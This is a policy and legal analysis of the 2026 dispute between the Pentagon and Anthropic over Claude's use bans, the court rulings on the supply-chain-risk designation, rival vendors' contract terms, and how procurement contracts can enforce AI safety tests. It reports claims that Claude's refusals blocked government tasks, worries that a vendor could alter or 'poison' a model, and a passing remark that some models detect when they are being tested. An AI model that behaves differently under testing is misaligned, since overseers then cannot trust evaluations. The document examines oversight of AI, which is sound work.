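In fall 2025, the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From December 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft language by email. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every one of the department's contracts for AI services.

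Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions on the grounds that the country needed it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

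The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company that does business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government later conceded in court that it had no legal basis for the ban.

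Civilian agencies quickly stopped using Anthropic's models. On the same day, GSA suspended them on USAi, its AI platform for agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department officials told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security departments cut off access over the following days.

The Pentagon produced most of its paperwork after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

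### The case for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon's basic argument is that in a democracy, the decision to carry out a lawful operation belongs to the government, not to a supplier like Anthropic, whose executives nobody elected. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and officials answer to both.

Officials also made a practical argument, telling Axios that the military could not argue over individual uses with a company before or after the fact. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. A commander under attack by a swarm of drones might not have time to call. The problem would grow with the number of suppliers, since each could have its own list of forbidden uses.

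The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic feared. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* quotes a March filing in which the Pentagon said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that it did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". It still would not sign the bans, plausibly because somebody has to decide what counts as "mass" surveillance or an "autonomous" weapon, and it did not want a supplier to have any say in that.

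According to the legal site Lawfare, the government also argued that undisclosed guardrails inside the model, based on the company's private morality, could endanger troops and civilians. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that it was worrying to see corporations make determinations in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations".

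### The case for refusing to sell

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in his February 26 statement that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He argued that a company may still decline to sell its product for a job it thinks the product can't do safely, just as an aircraft maker can refuse to approve a plane for a load it has never tested.

The argument for letting developers limit military use is strongest for weapons. Although the Pentagon knows far more about war, a developer may know more about how its model fails. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, and believed the model could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. In a January email, Amodei said the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

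The surveillance ban is harder to defend on grounds of reliability. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, but its main concern was that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote current laws. Staff once had to read records one at a time, which limited how many people an agency could watch even when the law did not. A model removes that limit. This is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but Anthropic was asking for a rule that Congress had not passed, so the Pentagon's democratic objection has more force here.

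Even so, Anthropic's only way to impose that rule was to withhold its own product. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the court that if the model didn't meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it.

Anthropic's refusal gave it real bargaining power in February because Claude was the only leading model on the military's classified systems. A senior official conceded to Axios that replacing it would be massively disruptive. But that power was short-lived, since a supplier doesn't really have a veto if the customer can drop it. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI within hours of its deadline, and by May 1 it had agreements for classified work with at least seven companies.

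The two positions are partly compatible, because a government can refuse to buy a product with use limits and a company can refuse to sell one without them. Neither principle justifies the government punishing a company after talks fail, and that became the main question in court.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. The law firm Jones Walker explains that one applies only to the Defense Department, while the other applies across federal procurement and requires legal challenges to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on March 9, and they produced opposite results.

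| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
| Who might tamper with the system | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Also covers | The stop-use order and the ban on contractors' dealings | Only this designation |
| First ruling | March 26: designation blocked | April 8: designation left in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |

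The April and March rulings differed partly because the courts had different views of what was at stake. According to MLex, a legal news service, the Washington judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war.

In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Michael had written in his memo that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had not given Anthropic a chance to respond before punishing it.

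Lin also thought the designation failed under the law itself. The law concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, such as hiding malicious code in a component, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Michael's memo warned that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that a deployed model doesn't change, that the company can't access it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government offered no rebuttal to this evidence and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, but Lin pointed out that many software suppliers could do the same.

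The government's conduct also undermined its case. Besides Michael's friendly email, Lin cited the government's talks with Anthropic in April about Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defense. News reports at the time said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos.

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied less on secret sabotage than on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Katsas rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon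 had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. He found that prompt notice and a later chance to object satisfied due process.

The two courts interpreted similar incidents very differently. One set of refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or disliked how Anthropic fixed the problem. On the military operation, she found that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's role, and that Amodei had then assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Lin saw no reason in this to suspect sabotage, but Katsas thought it was a reason to doubt that Claude would perform.

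The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading seems better. The statute lists sabotage, malicious functions and data theft before the broader phrase "otherwise manipulate", which suggests that the phrase also refers to hidden or hostile acts. A buyer can read an open restriction before signing. The majority's view is still easier to defend than the government's position in California, because this law covers "any person", not only an adversary.

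The ruling matters to other suppliers because every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position. A company that wants to avoid being treated as Anthropic was now has a strong reason to accept "all lawful uses" without argument.

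On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

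Unless that happens, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling was also still in effect after the September decision. It protects Anthropic from the government-wide stop-use order and from the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company, but it does not require any agency to buy Claude.

### What OpenAI's limits forbid

OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks late on February 27, hours after the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the agreement reflected the company's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of "human responsibility for the use of force". The next day, OpenAI claimed that its deal had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified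 AI work, including Anthropic's.

OpenAI later revised the agreement. In September, it told The Intercept that the signed version forbids mass surveillance inside the United States, using OpenAI's models "to direct autonomous weapons systems", and "high-stakes automated decisions". These sound very similar to the limits the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic. They restrict the Pentagon only if they forbid something the law allows.

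The Pentagon says that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. If OpenAI's contract uses the term in the same sense, its ban on mass surveillance adds almost nothing to existing law. A broader ban could also restrict lawful activity, such as using a model to combine records that the government legally holds into profiles of millions of people, which would be a major addition. OpenAI's short description of the ban fits either meaning.

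Altman's phrase about human responsibility is close to existing Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Bloomberg noted that Altman's phrase stopped short of Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons. The policy is not a statute, and the Pentagon can waive it, so a contract that locked in today's version would add a little protection. A flat ban on using AI to direct autonomous weapons would add more, because the policy regulates these weapons but does not prohibit them.

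Even a flat ban would depend on the meaning of "direct". In the drone-swarm contest entry, OpenAI's models would translate commanders' spoken orders. The company says this is within its policies, and Axios reports that OpenAI's part excludes drone control, weapon integration and target selection. This distinction is real but narrow, because a mistranslated order could still send the drones to the wrong place.

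The limit on high-stakes automated decisions could go further beyond existing law than the others, because such decisions might include choosing whom to detain or which building to strike. But in February, according to Bloomberg, OpenAI described the limit more narrowly, as covering high-stakes automated systems that track behaviour. Outsiders cannot tell which description is closer without seeing the clause.

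The Intercept concluded that the deal, as drafted, allows any use the government considers legal. This is probably right. Hegseth's January memo required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, and the Pentagon is unlikely to have given OpenAI two firm bans on the same day it punished Anthropic for requesting them. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that OpenAI may instead have accepted terms like those the Pentagon had offered Anthropic. Those terms included some of Anthropic's own wording on surveillance and autonomy, but Anthropic thought the Pentagon could set the limits aside whenever it considered this necessary.

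OpenAI's technical limits may matter more than its contract's wording. Altman said the models would run only on cloud networks in classified settings, not on "edge" servers close to where the military uses them. This makes it harder to build a model into a weapon that has to work without a connection, and easier to cut off a system that goes wrong. OpenAI also said it keeps control of its safeguards and that staff with security clearances will work alongside officials. These measures could block even legal uses. But the Pentagon had asked the company for models with "minimal refusal rates", and the government has blacked out the contract's section on oversight, so outsiders can't judge how much control OpenAI kept.

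If OpenAI did keep meaningful safeguards, its models, like Anthropic's, could refuse a lawful order from a government user, which is one of the things the D.C. Circuit majority counted against Claude. The Pentagon's different treatment of the two companies would then be easier to explain by whether each was willing to sign than by the risk that its models would refuse.

### What is known about Google and xAI

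Much less is known about the other two companies. In February, a senior official told Axios that one developer had accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification. Another source identified the developer as xAI, which did not comment. The official expected Google and OpenAI to agree too, but people familiar with those talks were less sure.

Google declined to comment at the time. It later joined the May 1 agreements, which the Pentagon said were for "lawful operational use". In 2025, Google had dropped its ban on using its AI for surveillance and for technologies mainly meant to injure people, so it may have had fewer limits to negotiate. Neither Google nor xAI answered The Intercept's questions about their contracts, and the government had not released their classified agreements. Those agreements may contain limits, but neither company has publicly claimed any like those OpenAI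 describes.

For unclassified work, the difference between the companies' terms may not matter much. Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all lifted their ordinary safeguards for this work, but one source said people mostly used the tools to make slides faster. The terms matter more on classified networks, where officials plan operations and analyse intelligence.

### When the buyer wants fewer limits

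People who try to make AI safer through contracts usually assume that the buyer wants the safeguards. A benefits agency has reason to demand a chatbot that quotes the rules correctly, because it has to handle the complaints when the chatbot gets them wrong. The Pentagon has a similar interest in reliability, because a model that misidentifies a target could get American troops killed.

The buyer has less interest in a limit that protects people outside the contract. An American whose records end up in a surveillance system is not a party to the deal and will probably never hear of it. The buyer gains the extra power, while others bear most of the risk. In this dispute, the supplier argued for the limits over the buyer's objections. Similarly, on the civilian side, GSA narrowed the broad licence in its first draft clause only after industry objected.

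Suppliers cannot be relied on to protect the public either, because they want the business and refusing can be ruinous. Anthropic told the court that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Few companies could risk that, and a rival was ready to sign the same evening. According to Axios, one person involved in the talks acknowledged that the fight was useful for setting the tone of negotiations with the other developers.

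The conflict of interest also affected the risk assessment. Under Pentagon regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should assess a supplier's risk before the secretary designates it. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over this job for AI after a reorganisation, but Lin noted nobody had amended the regulation. If the Pentagon had followed the existing rule, the assessment would at least have come from someone who was not trying to close the deal.

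The public learned these details only because the negotiations failed. The two sides had exchanged drafts privately for about three months, with occasional leaks to the press. After Anthropic sued, the government filed its entire administrative record on the court's public docket, including the emails, Michael's memo and Hegseth's determination. As a result, outsiders know more about the terms Anthropic rejected than about those Google and xAI accepted.

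The Pentagon could fix this by publishing the use limits in each of its AI agreements. Publishing them would reveal little about how the military uses the models, and the government put its argument with Anthropic on the public record without asking to seal it. Congress could then compare the suppliers' terms and decide whether to make any of the limits law. A statutory limit would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching suppliers.

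## Whether a contract can enforce a safety requirement

Congress has not set safety limits for the AI that agencies buy, so the federal government mostly imposes safety duties on its suppliers through contracts. A safety term works only if the duty is specific enough to measure, the agency can get evidence of compliance, and someone notices a breach. The contract or the law must also provide a remedy, and the agency must be willing to use it.

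### One chatbot and two safety terms

Suppose the benefits agency's order had said only that "the system shall be safe". When the chatbot put a repealed income limit into 37 letters, the agency might have called that unsafe. The vendor could have replied that every chatbot makes mistakes and that the agency's own staff checked each letter. A judge would then have had to decide what "safe" meant, with little settled industry practice as a guide.

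A better term might require the vendor to give 30 days' written notice before changing the model, and to attach the new version's results on a named test. In this example, an independent laboratory tests the new version on 600 past queries that the vendor has never seen. If more than 24 answers misquote a rule, the vendor can't make the change. That limit matches the 4 percent error rate in the agency's January test.

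| Step | "The system shall be safe" | Notice with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Each side has its own idea of "safe" | A deadline, a document and a number |
| Evidence | Whatever the vendor chooses to share | The notice and the laboratory's report |
| Detection | Somebody complains about a letter | The version in use doesn't match the last notice |
| Remedy | The agency must first prove that the errors broke the contract | A missed notice or a failed test is itself a breach |
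| Willingness | An official faces a long argument | The breach is clear, but the agency may still need the chatbot |

The second term is much easier to enforce, but the pass mark needs care. If version 4.1 had a true error rate of exactly 4 percent, it would still make more than 24 errors by chance about 45 percent of the time. Allowing 32 errors would cut the risk of failing by chance to about 4 percent, but a version with a true error rate of 6 percent would then pass more than a quarter of the time. A test with 2,400 queries would halve the margin of error but take four times the work.

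The contract also needs to define "changing the model" to include rewriting its instructions and loosening its filters, since neither changes the version number. The test checks only whether the chatbot misquotes rules, so a chatbot could pass it and still show one claimant's file to another.

A measurable safety requirement is harder to write for the most serious risks from frontier models. An agency can count how often a model misquotes rules, but there is no agreed limit on how much help a model may give with a cyberattack. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so passing a test is weaker evidence that they will be safe in real use. A contract can still require the vendor to run specified tests and report the results honestly.

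### Getting the evidence

In the Federal Register's *Request for Information* (2024), OMB asked the public which tests vendors should run, which agencies should run themselves, and what contract language would secure access to the documents. In *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability*, Coglianese and Lampmann (2021) had already proposed that contracts make vendors show what a system is for, that it works correctly, and that the agency is using it as intended. In their view, a system's goal and test results should not count as trade secrets, because they don't reveal how the vendor built it.

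The main example in *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) is a Houston school district that used a private firm's algorithm to rate teachers and help decide whom to dismiss. When the teachers' union sued, the firm claimed trade secrecy, and the district couldn't explain its own scores in court. The judge allowed the case to go to a jury, and the district later agreed to stop dismissing teachers primarily because of their scores. An agency therefore has its own reason to demand evidence from vendors, since it may need that evidence to defend itself.

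Two papers draw different lessons from Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman's study of public contracts. Mulligan and Bamberger stress that of 42 agencies in 23 states, only one could supply its algorithm and details of how the developer had built it. Most had no record of what problem the system should solve or how to measure success. Coglianese and Lampmann note that many of the contracts did not give vendors all the secrecy they wanted, and that vendors made fewer excessive secrecy claims when they had to mark each secret passage themselves. The study supports both readings, because agencies can negotiate for evidence, but most of those studied had not decided what they needed to know.

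Agencies can also gather evidence themselves. According to Pullin and colleagues, GSA's June draft clause would have let the government test a model without warning and keep its questions secret unless it relied on the results to penalise the vendor. This would have made it hard for a vendor to prepare a model for the test. The draft would also have required vendors to keep their logs for 90 days as part of incident reporting, so that an agency could investigate the incident.

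Agencies need staff to run those tests and read those logs. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns that the acquisition workforce is losing people to retirements, buyouts and layoffs just as officials get more discretion to waive rules. Civilian agencies left required safeguard information blank for most of their own high-impact AI uses in operation, so they may not check a vendor's notices any more carefully.

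### What an agency can do about a breach

An agency usually starts by telling the vendor in writing what is wrong and giving it time to fix the problem. This suits AI well, because a vendor can often go back to the previous version within hours. The agency can also refuse to pay for work that doesn't meet the contract, or pay less for it.

Withholding payment is an empty threat under a $1 deal. Agreements that charge by use give agencies more financial leverage.

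If the vendor doesn't fix the problem, the agency can terminate the contract for cause and claim the extra cost of buying a replacement. It must also report the termination to a federal database of contractor misconduct, much of which the public can read, so this is one of the few ways an outsider might learn of a breach. The agency can instead end the contract "for convenience", without blaming anyone, which is quicker but adds no record of misconduct to the database.

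GSA's June draft added a remedy specific to AI. According to Crowell & Moring, a vendor that failed to correct a problem after written notice could have to pay the reasonable cost of removing its system, up to a cap. That liability applied to the "unbiased AI" principles but not to the notices about weakened safeguards, so a vendor that hid a dangerous change would have faced only the ordinary remedies.

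Agencies can also refuse to deal with a vendor again. A poor performance review can count against a vendor when it next bids for a contract. In serious cases, an official can debar a vendor from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. Officials are supposed to use debarment to protect the government, not to punish the vendor.

### When a vendor lies

The False Claims Act is the strongest remedy, but it applies only if the vendor knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. The vendor then owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of thousands of dollars for each false claim. A private person, often an employee, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The law covers any request for federal money, so it also applies to other transaction agreements.

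A cybersecurity case shows how a contract might enforce a safety requirement for AI. In March 2025, the defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations about its security. According to the Justice Department, the company had to follow a published list of security controls and report its compliance as a score between −203 and 110. In January 2021, it reported a score of 104. In July 2022, an outside consultant told MORSECORP that the true score was −142, but the company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000.

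The better chatbot term names a test and requires the vendor to report a numerical result, which are the features that made this case possible. If the vendor invented a passing score, a whistleblower could compare the report with the laboratory's files. It would be much harder to prove that a vendor lied when it called its system "safe". But the false security score in this case stood for more than two years, longer than many AI models stay in use.

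The agency's own behaviour can also ruin a case. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a falsehood must be material to the government's decision to pay. If an agency knows that a vendor has broken a rule and keeps paying in full, that is strong evidence that the rule was not material. An agency that ignores a vendor's late notices for a year may therefore weaken a later lawsuit over them. The Justice Department can also ask a court to dismiss a whistleblower's case, and courts usually agree.

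### People and companies outside the contract

The caller who received a wrong letter has the most direct interest in the chatbot's accuracy, but she probably can't sue the vendor for breaking its contract with the agency. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected such a suit by a county whose clinics were supposed to benefit from price limits in agreements between drug makers and the government. The caller could challenge the agency's decision about her benefits, as the Houston teachers challenged their employer. A whistleblower can sue under the False Claims Act, but only over fraud against the government.

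Competitors have more power to challenge a purchase than the people it affects. A losing bidder can protest how the agency chose the winner, for example by arguing that the winner's model failed a required test. Mulligan and Bamberger point out that procurement law generally allows only competitors to bring challenges. But once the contract has begun, competitors have little reason or right to monitor whether the winner keeps its promises.

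A contract doesn't automatically bind the company that made the model. An agency that buys from a reseller can penalise only the reseller, whose agreement with the developer may let the developer change the model at any time. If the reseller promises 30 days' notice of changes, the agency should ask to see a matching promise from the developer before the agency signs.

### When the buyer depends on the supplier

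Agencies are most likely to use their remedies when they have another supplier. Toh and Ayoub report, for example, that the Army reassigned Microsoft's contract for augmented reality headsets to Anduril, which makes autonomous military systems, after Microsoft failed to produce an effective prototype.

Only a few companies make frontier models, and switching between them means retraining staff and repeating tests. An agency that has built its call centre around a chatbot might accept a late notice rather than shut the chatbot down. The agency could protect itself by keeping a second supplier ready and including a less drastic remedy in the contract, such as the right to stay on the old version for 90 days.

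The same steps apply when a contract limits the buyer, but the remedies are much weaker. Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that under a standard federal contract, a vendor that objects to the government's actions must usually keep working and seek compensation afterwards, when the surveillance or strike has already happened. Under an other transaction agreement, the vendor has only the dispute procedures it negotiated. It might have the right to withdraw its model, but Tillipman cites a report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

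A limit on the buyer can also be vague in the buyer's favour. OpenAI's published contract language bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the agreement locks in today's rules. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that the agreement probably doesn't. If that is right, the Pentagon could narrow the limit by rewriting its own policy.

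Tillipman thinks filters run by the developer may protect better than contract terms. But she notes that the Pentagon, in its AI strategy, tells officials to use models free from usage policies that limit lawful military uses. This instruction may also cover filters.

### How far a president can use purchasing power

A president who wanted every federal AI contract to include a safety test would probably rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. The act lets the president set purchasing policies that serve an "economical and efficient" system. In 1979, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld President Carter's use of the act to make contractors follow wage and price limits. The judges found a close enough link between those limits and the cost of government purchases.

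President Biden tested this power in September 2021 with an order that led to a COVID-19 vaccine requirement for contractors' employees. The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, making contracts cheaper and faster. Several states sued, and three federal appeals courts ruled against the order, in *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022) and *Kentucky v. Biden* (2023). In the Kentucky case, the judges thought the law was meant to make the government's purchasing system efficient, not contractors' workforces, a distinction that would matter for AI.

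Another appeals court sided with Biden in April 2023. He revoked the order the next month, and that court later vacated its ruling because the dispute was over. The Supreme Court never settled the question, so courts in different parts of the country would apply different precedents to a future order.

A safety test for AI has a much stronger legal basis than the vaccine rule if it covers only the model the government is buying. Buyers have long specified how a product should perform, and a chatbot that misquotes benefit rules costs an agency money. The legal basis weakens as the requirement has less to do with the product. An order that made a developer test its internal-only models before it could sell the government a different one would be more like the vaccine rule. Safety researchers might care most about those internal models, but Congress would have a stronger legal basis than the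 president for regulating them.

The Constitution also bars officials from using contracts to punish speech. Judge Lin, for example, found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In addition, the law normally requires agencies to seek public comment on purchasing policies that impose significant costs on contractors.

### The debate over governing AI through purchasing

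Coglianese and Lampmann think contracts are a good place to start regulating the government's use of AI. Officials can add terms without waiting for Congress, fit them to each use, and revise them as technology changes. They also hope vendors will find it easier to adopt the same standards for all their customers. The Regulatory Review's *The Procurement Path to AI Governance* (2022) makes a similar argument and cites data encryption as a government standard that private companies came to match.

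Their best evidence comes from California cities that required their own buildings to meet LEED, a voluntary standard for energy efficiency. More private builders then followed the standard, both in those cities and in neighbouring towns. But LEED was already detailed when the cities adopted it. Coglianese and Lampmann cite a list of more than 150 sets of voluntary AI principles, which suggests that AI buyers had no obvious equivalent. AI developers can also make separate products for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, so a federal requirement might not affect what they sell to anyone else.

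Military buyers may have more influence over design because they often pay for a system before it exists. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that a legal review determines whether the military may use a weapon, while purchasing requirements can shape the weapon from the start. This argument applies better to a custom targeting system than to a general-purpose model that the developer trained before the Pentagon asked for it.

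In "Procurement as Policy", Mulligan and Bamberger argue against what they call a procurement mindset. They think an agency often makes policy when it chooses an AI system. For example, Wisconsin judges used software to help sentence defendants, but the state's courts never established how it took gender into account. If officials had written a sentencing rule, they would have had to decide how to treat gender themselves, but the state seems to have left that decision to the software company.

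Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to explain such choices publicly, involve outside experts, and build systems that let staff see and question the values behind them. Agencies can do this and still use contracts. Coglianese and Lampmann also call for public input on contract terms, and GSA, for example, substantially changed its AI clause after publishing drafts and taking comments. The Pentagon, by contrast, negotiated its use limits in private.

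Tillipman goes further, arguing that contracts lack the public debate and permanence of laws, and that they bind only the parties that sign them. According to an article on Lawfare, only legislation can outlast a change of supplier or president. These objections are persuasive for surveillance and lethal force, where the people at risk have no say in the contract. They matter much less for a benefits chatbot, because Congress doesn't need to decide how often the chatbot may misquote a rule, and the agency knows more about the rules.

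### What cloud security can teach

The federal government already has a purchasing requirement that resembles a safety test. OMB created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 to check the security of cloud services that agencies use, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. Under its traditional process, a provider adopts a standard set of security controls, and an independent assessor tests them. A federal agency then decides whether to authorise the service. Other agencies can reuse the results, so they don't each need a full team of testers. The provider must keep supplying security data and be reassessed regularly.

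FedRAMP solves several of the problems with ordinary safety terms because it has a published standard, independent evidence, and checks that continue after the purchase. Its requirements can also extend to firms that the prime contractor uses. In the MORSECORP case, part of the complaint was that the company had let another firm host its email without ensuring that the firm met security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's.

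But GAO reported in December 2019 that 15 of 24 large agencies sometimes used cloud services without the required FedRAMP authorisation. One agency used 90 such services, and the other 14 used 157 between them. Companies have also complained for years that authorisation is slow and expensive, which tends to favour large suppliers. Providers normally pay their own assessors, which gives assessors some reason not to upset them.

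A FedRAMP authorisation covers whether a service protects its data and systems, which leaves out most of the questions raised by frontier models. A chatbot could be authorised and still misquote the income limit. A similar programme for model behaviour would need its own standard, which would have to change much faster than a list of security controls because a new model may have abilities that last year's tests did not cover.

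### Proposals to test frontier models before purchase

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could help write such a standard. In March 2026, it agreed to help GSA evaluate models on GSA's USAi platform. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the two will write guidelines for testing models before deployment and create tools for measuring how the models perform afterwards. GSA says the work will include hands-on tests in real federal workflows.

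This could ease the shortage of testing staff, because one expert team could do work that dozens of agencies would otherwise repeat. But neither announcement mentions a minimum score or a ban on buying untested models, so an agency could see a worrying result and still buy the model.

The government's main programme for testing frontier models is voluntary and separate from purchasing. President Trump set it up on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, security agencies use classified tests to identify models with advanced cyber abilities. Participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. As of September, the White House had not published the detailed framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for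 testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, while agencies keep the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP. Under FedRAMP, providers pay for their own assessments, and the proposal would avoid this problem because the centres don't depend on AI developers for money. The proposal would improve the tests, but it would not require agencies to buy only models that pass.

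Other recent efforts also do not work through government purchasing. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to review advanced AI systems, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Those reviews would be mandatory whether or not a developer sold anything to the government. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

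A purchase requirement would fall between these approaches. GSA could refuse to list a frontier model in its catalogue until CAISI or an independent laboratory had tested it, and require another test after each major change. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes the June order as saying that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A catalogue rule would arguably differ, because a developer could still release an untested model to everyone else. It would still need its own legal basis, and the 1949 purchasing law seems the most likely one.

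The requirement would delay agencies, which might wait weeks for a model that the public could already use. It would also make the choice of tests more important. GSA's March draft would have made it a condition of purchase that models not refuse requests because of a vendor's own policies. A government that can demand a safety test can use the same power to demand a model with fewer safeguards, so the law should specify what the tests are for.

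## How much of one model's deployment the records capture

A ban on buying untested models would not cover the models that agencies already use. If somebody found a dangerous flaw in one of them, officials would need to find every office and contractor that relied on it. The government had to attempt this kind of search in 2026, after President Trump's February 27 order to stop using Anthropic's technology. Claude should be one of the easier models to trace, because its name is well known and customers can't download it. They get it from Anthropic or from a company that has a deal with Anthropic, so there should be an account or a bill for every use.

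### What an outsider could find on the day of the order

A search of the award data for "Anthropic" would have found the company's 2025 prototype agreement with the Pentagon but missed most civilian use. GSA (2025) announced in August that all three branches of government could get Claude for $1, and an order at that price doesn't require an award record. Congress and the courts don't file AI inventories either, so no routine record would show whether they had accepted the offer.

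Even for the agencies, it was unclear how many had taken the offer, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The health department, HHS, had taken it and opened Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. FedScoop noted at the time that the email announcing this to staff gave no contract details.

The use-case inventories, which agencies had published only a month before the order, were more helpful. FedScoop reviewed the inventories of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. In the combined list published in April, Government Executive counted 25 uses of Claude, mostly at the State Department and HHS. These made up less than 1 percent of all entries, while Microsoft's Copilot had 102.

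A few entries were more detailed than the rules required. NASA listed a pilot chatbot that helped staff at Goddard Space Flight Center edit documents and understand code. It also listed a chatbot planned for Langley Research Center that would handle sensitive but unclassified information. Both entries listed the model as Claude's Sonnet 3.5, so a reader who heard of a flaw in that version could have contacted the two NASA centres directly.

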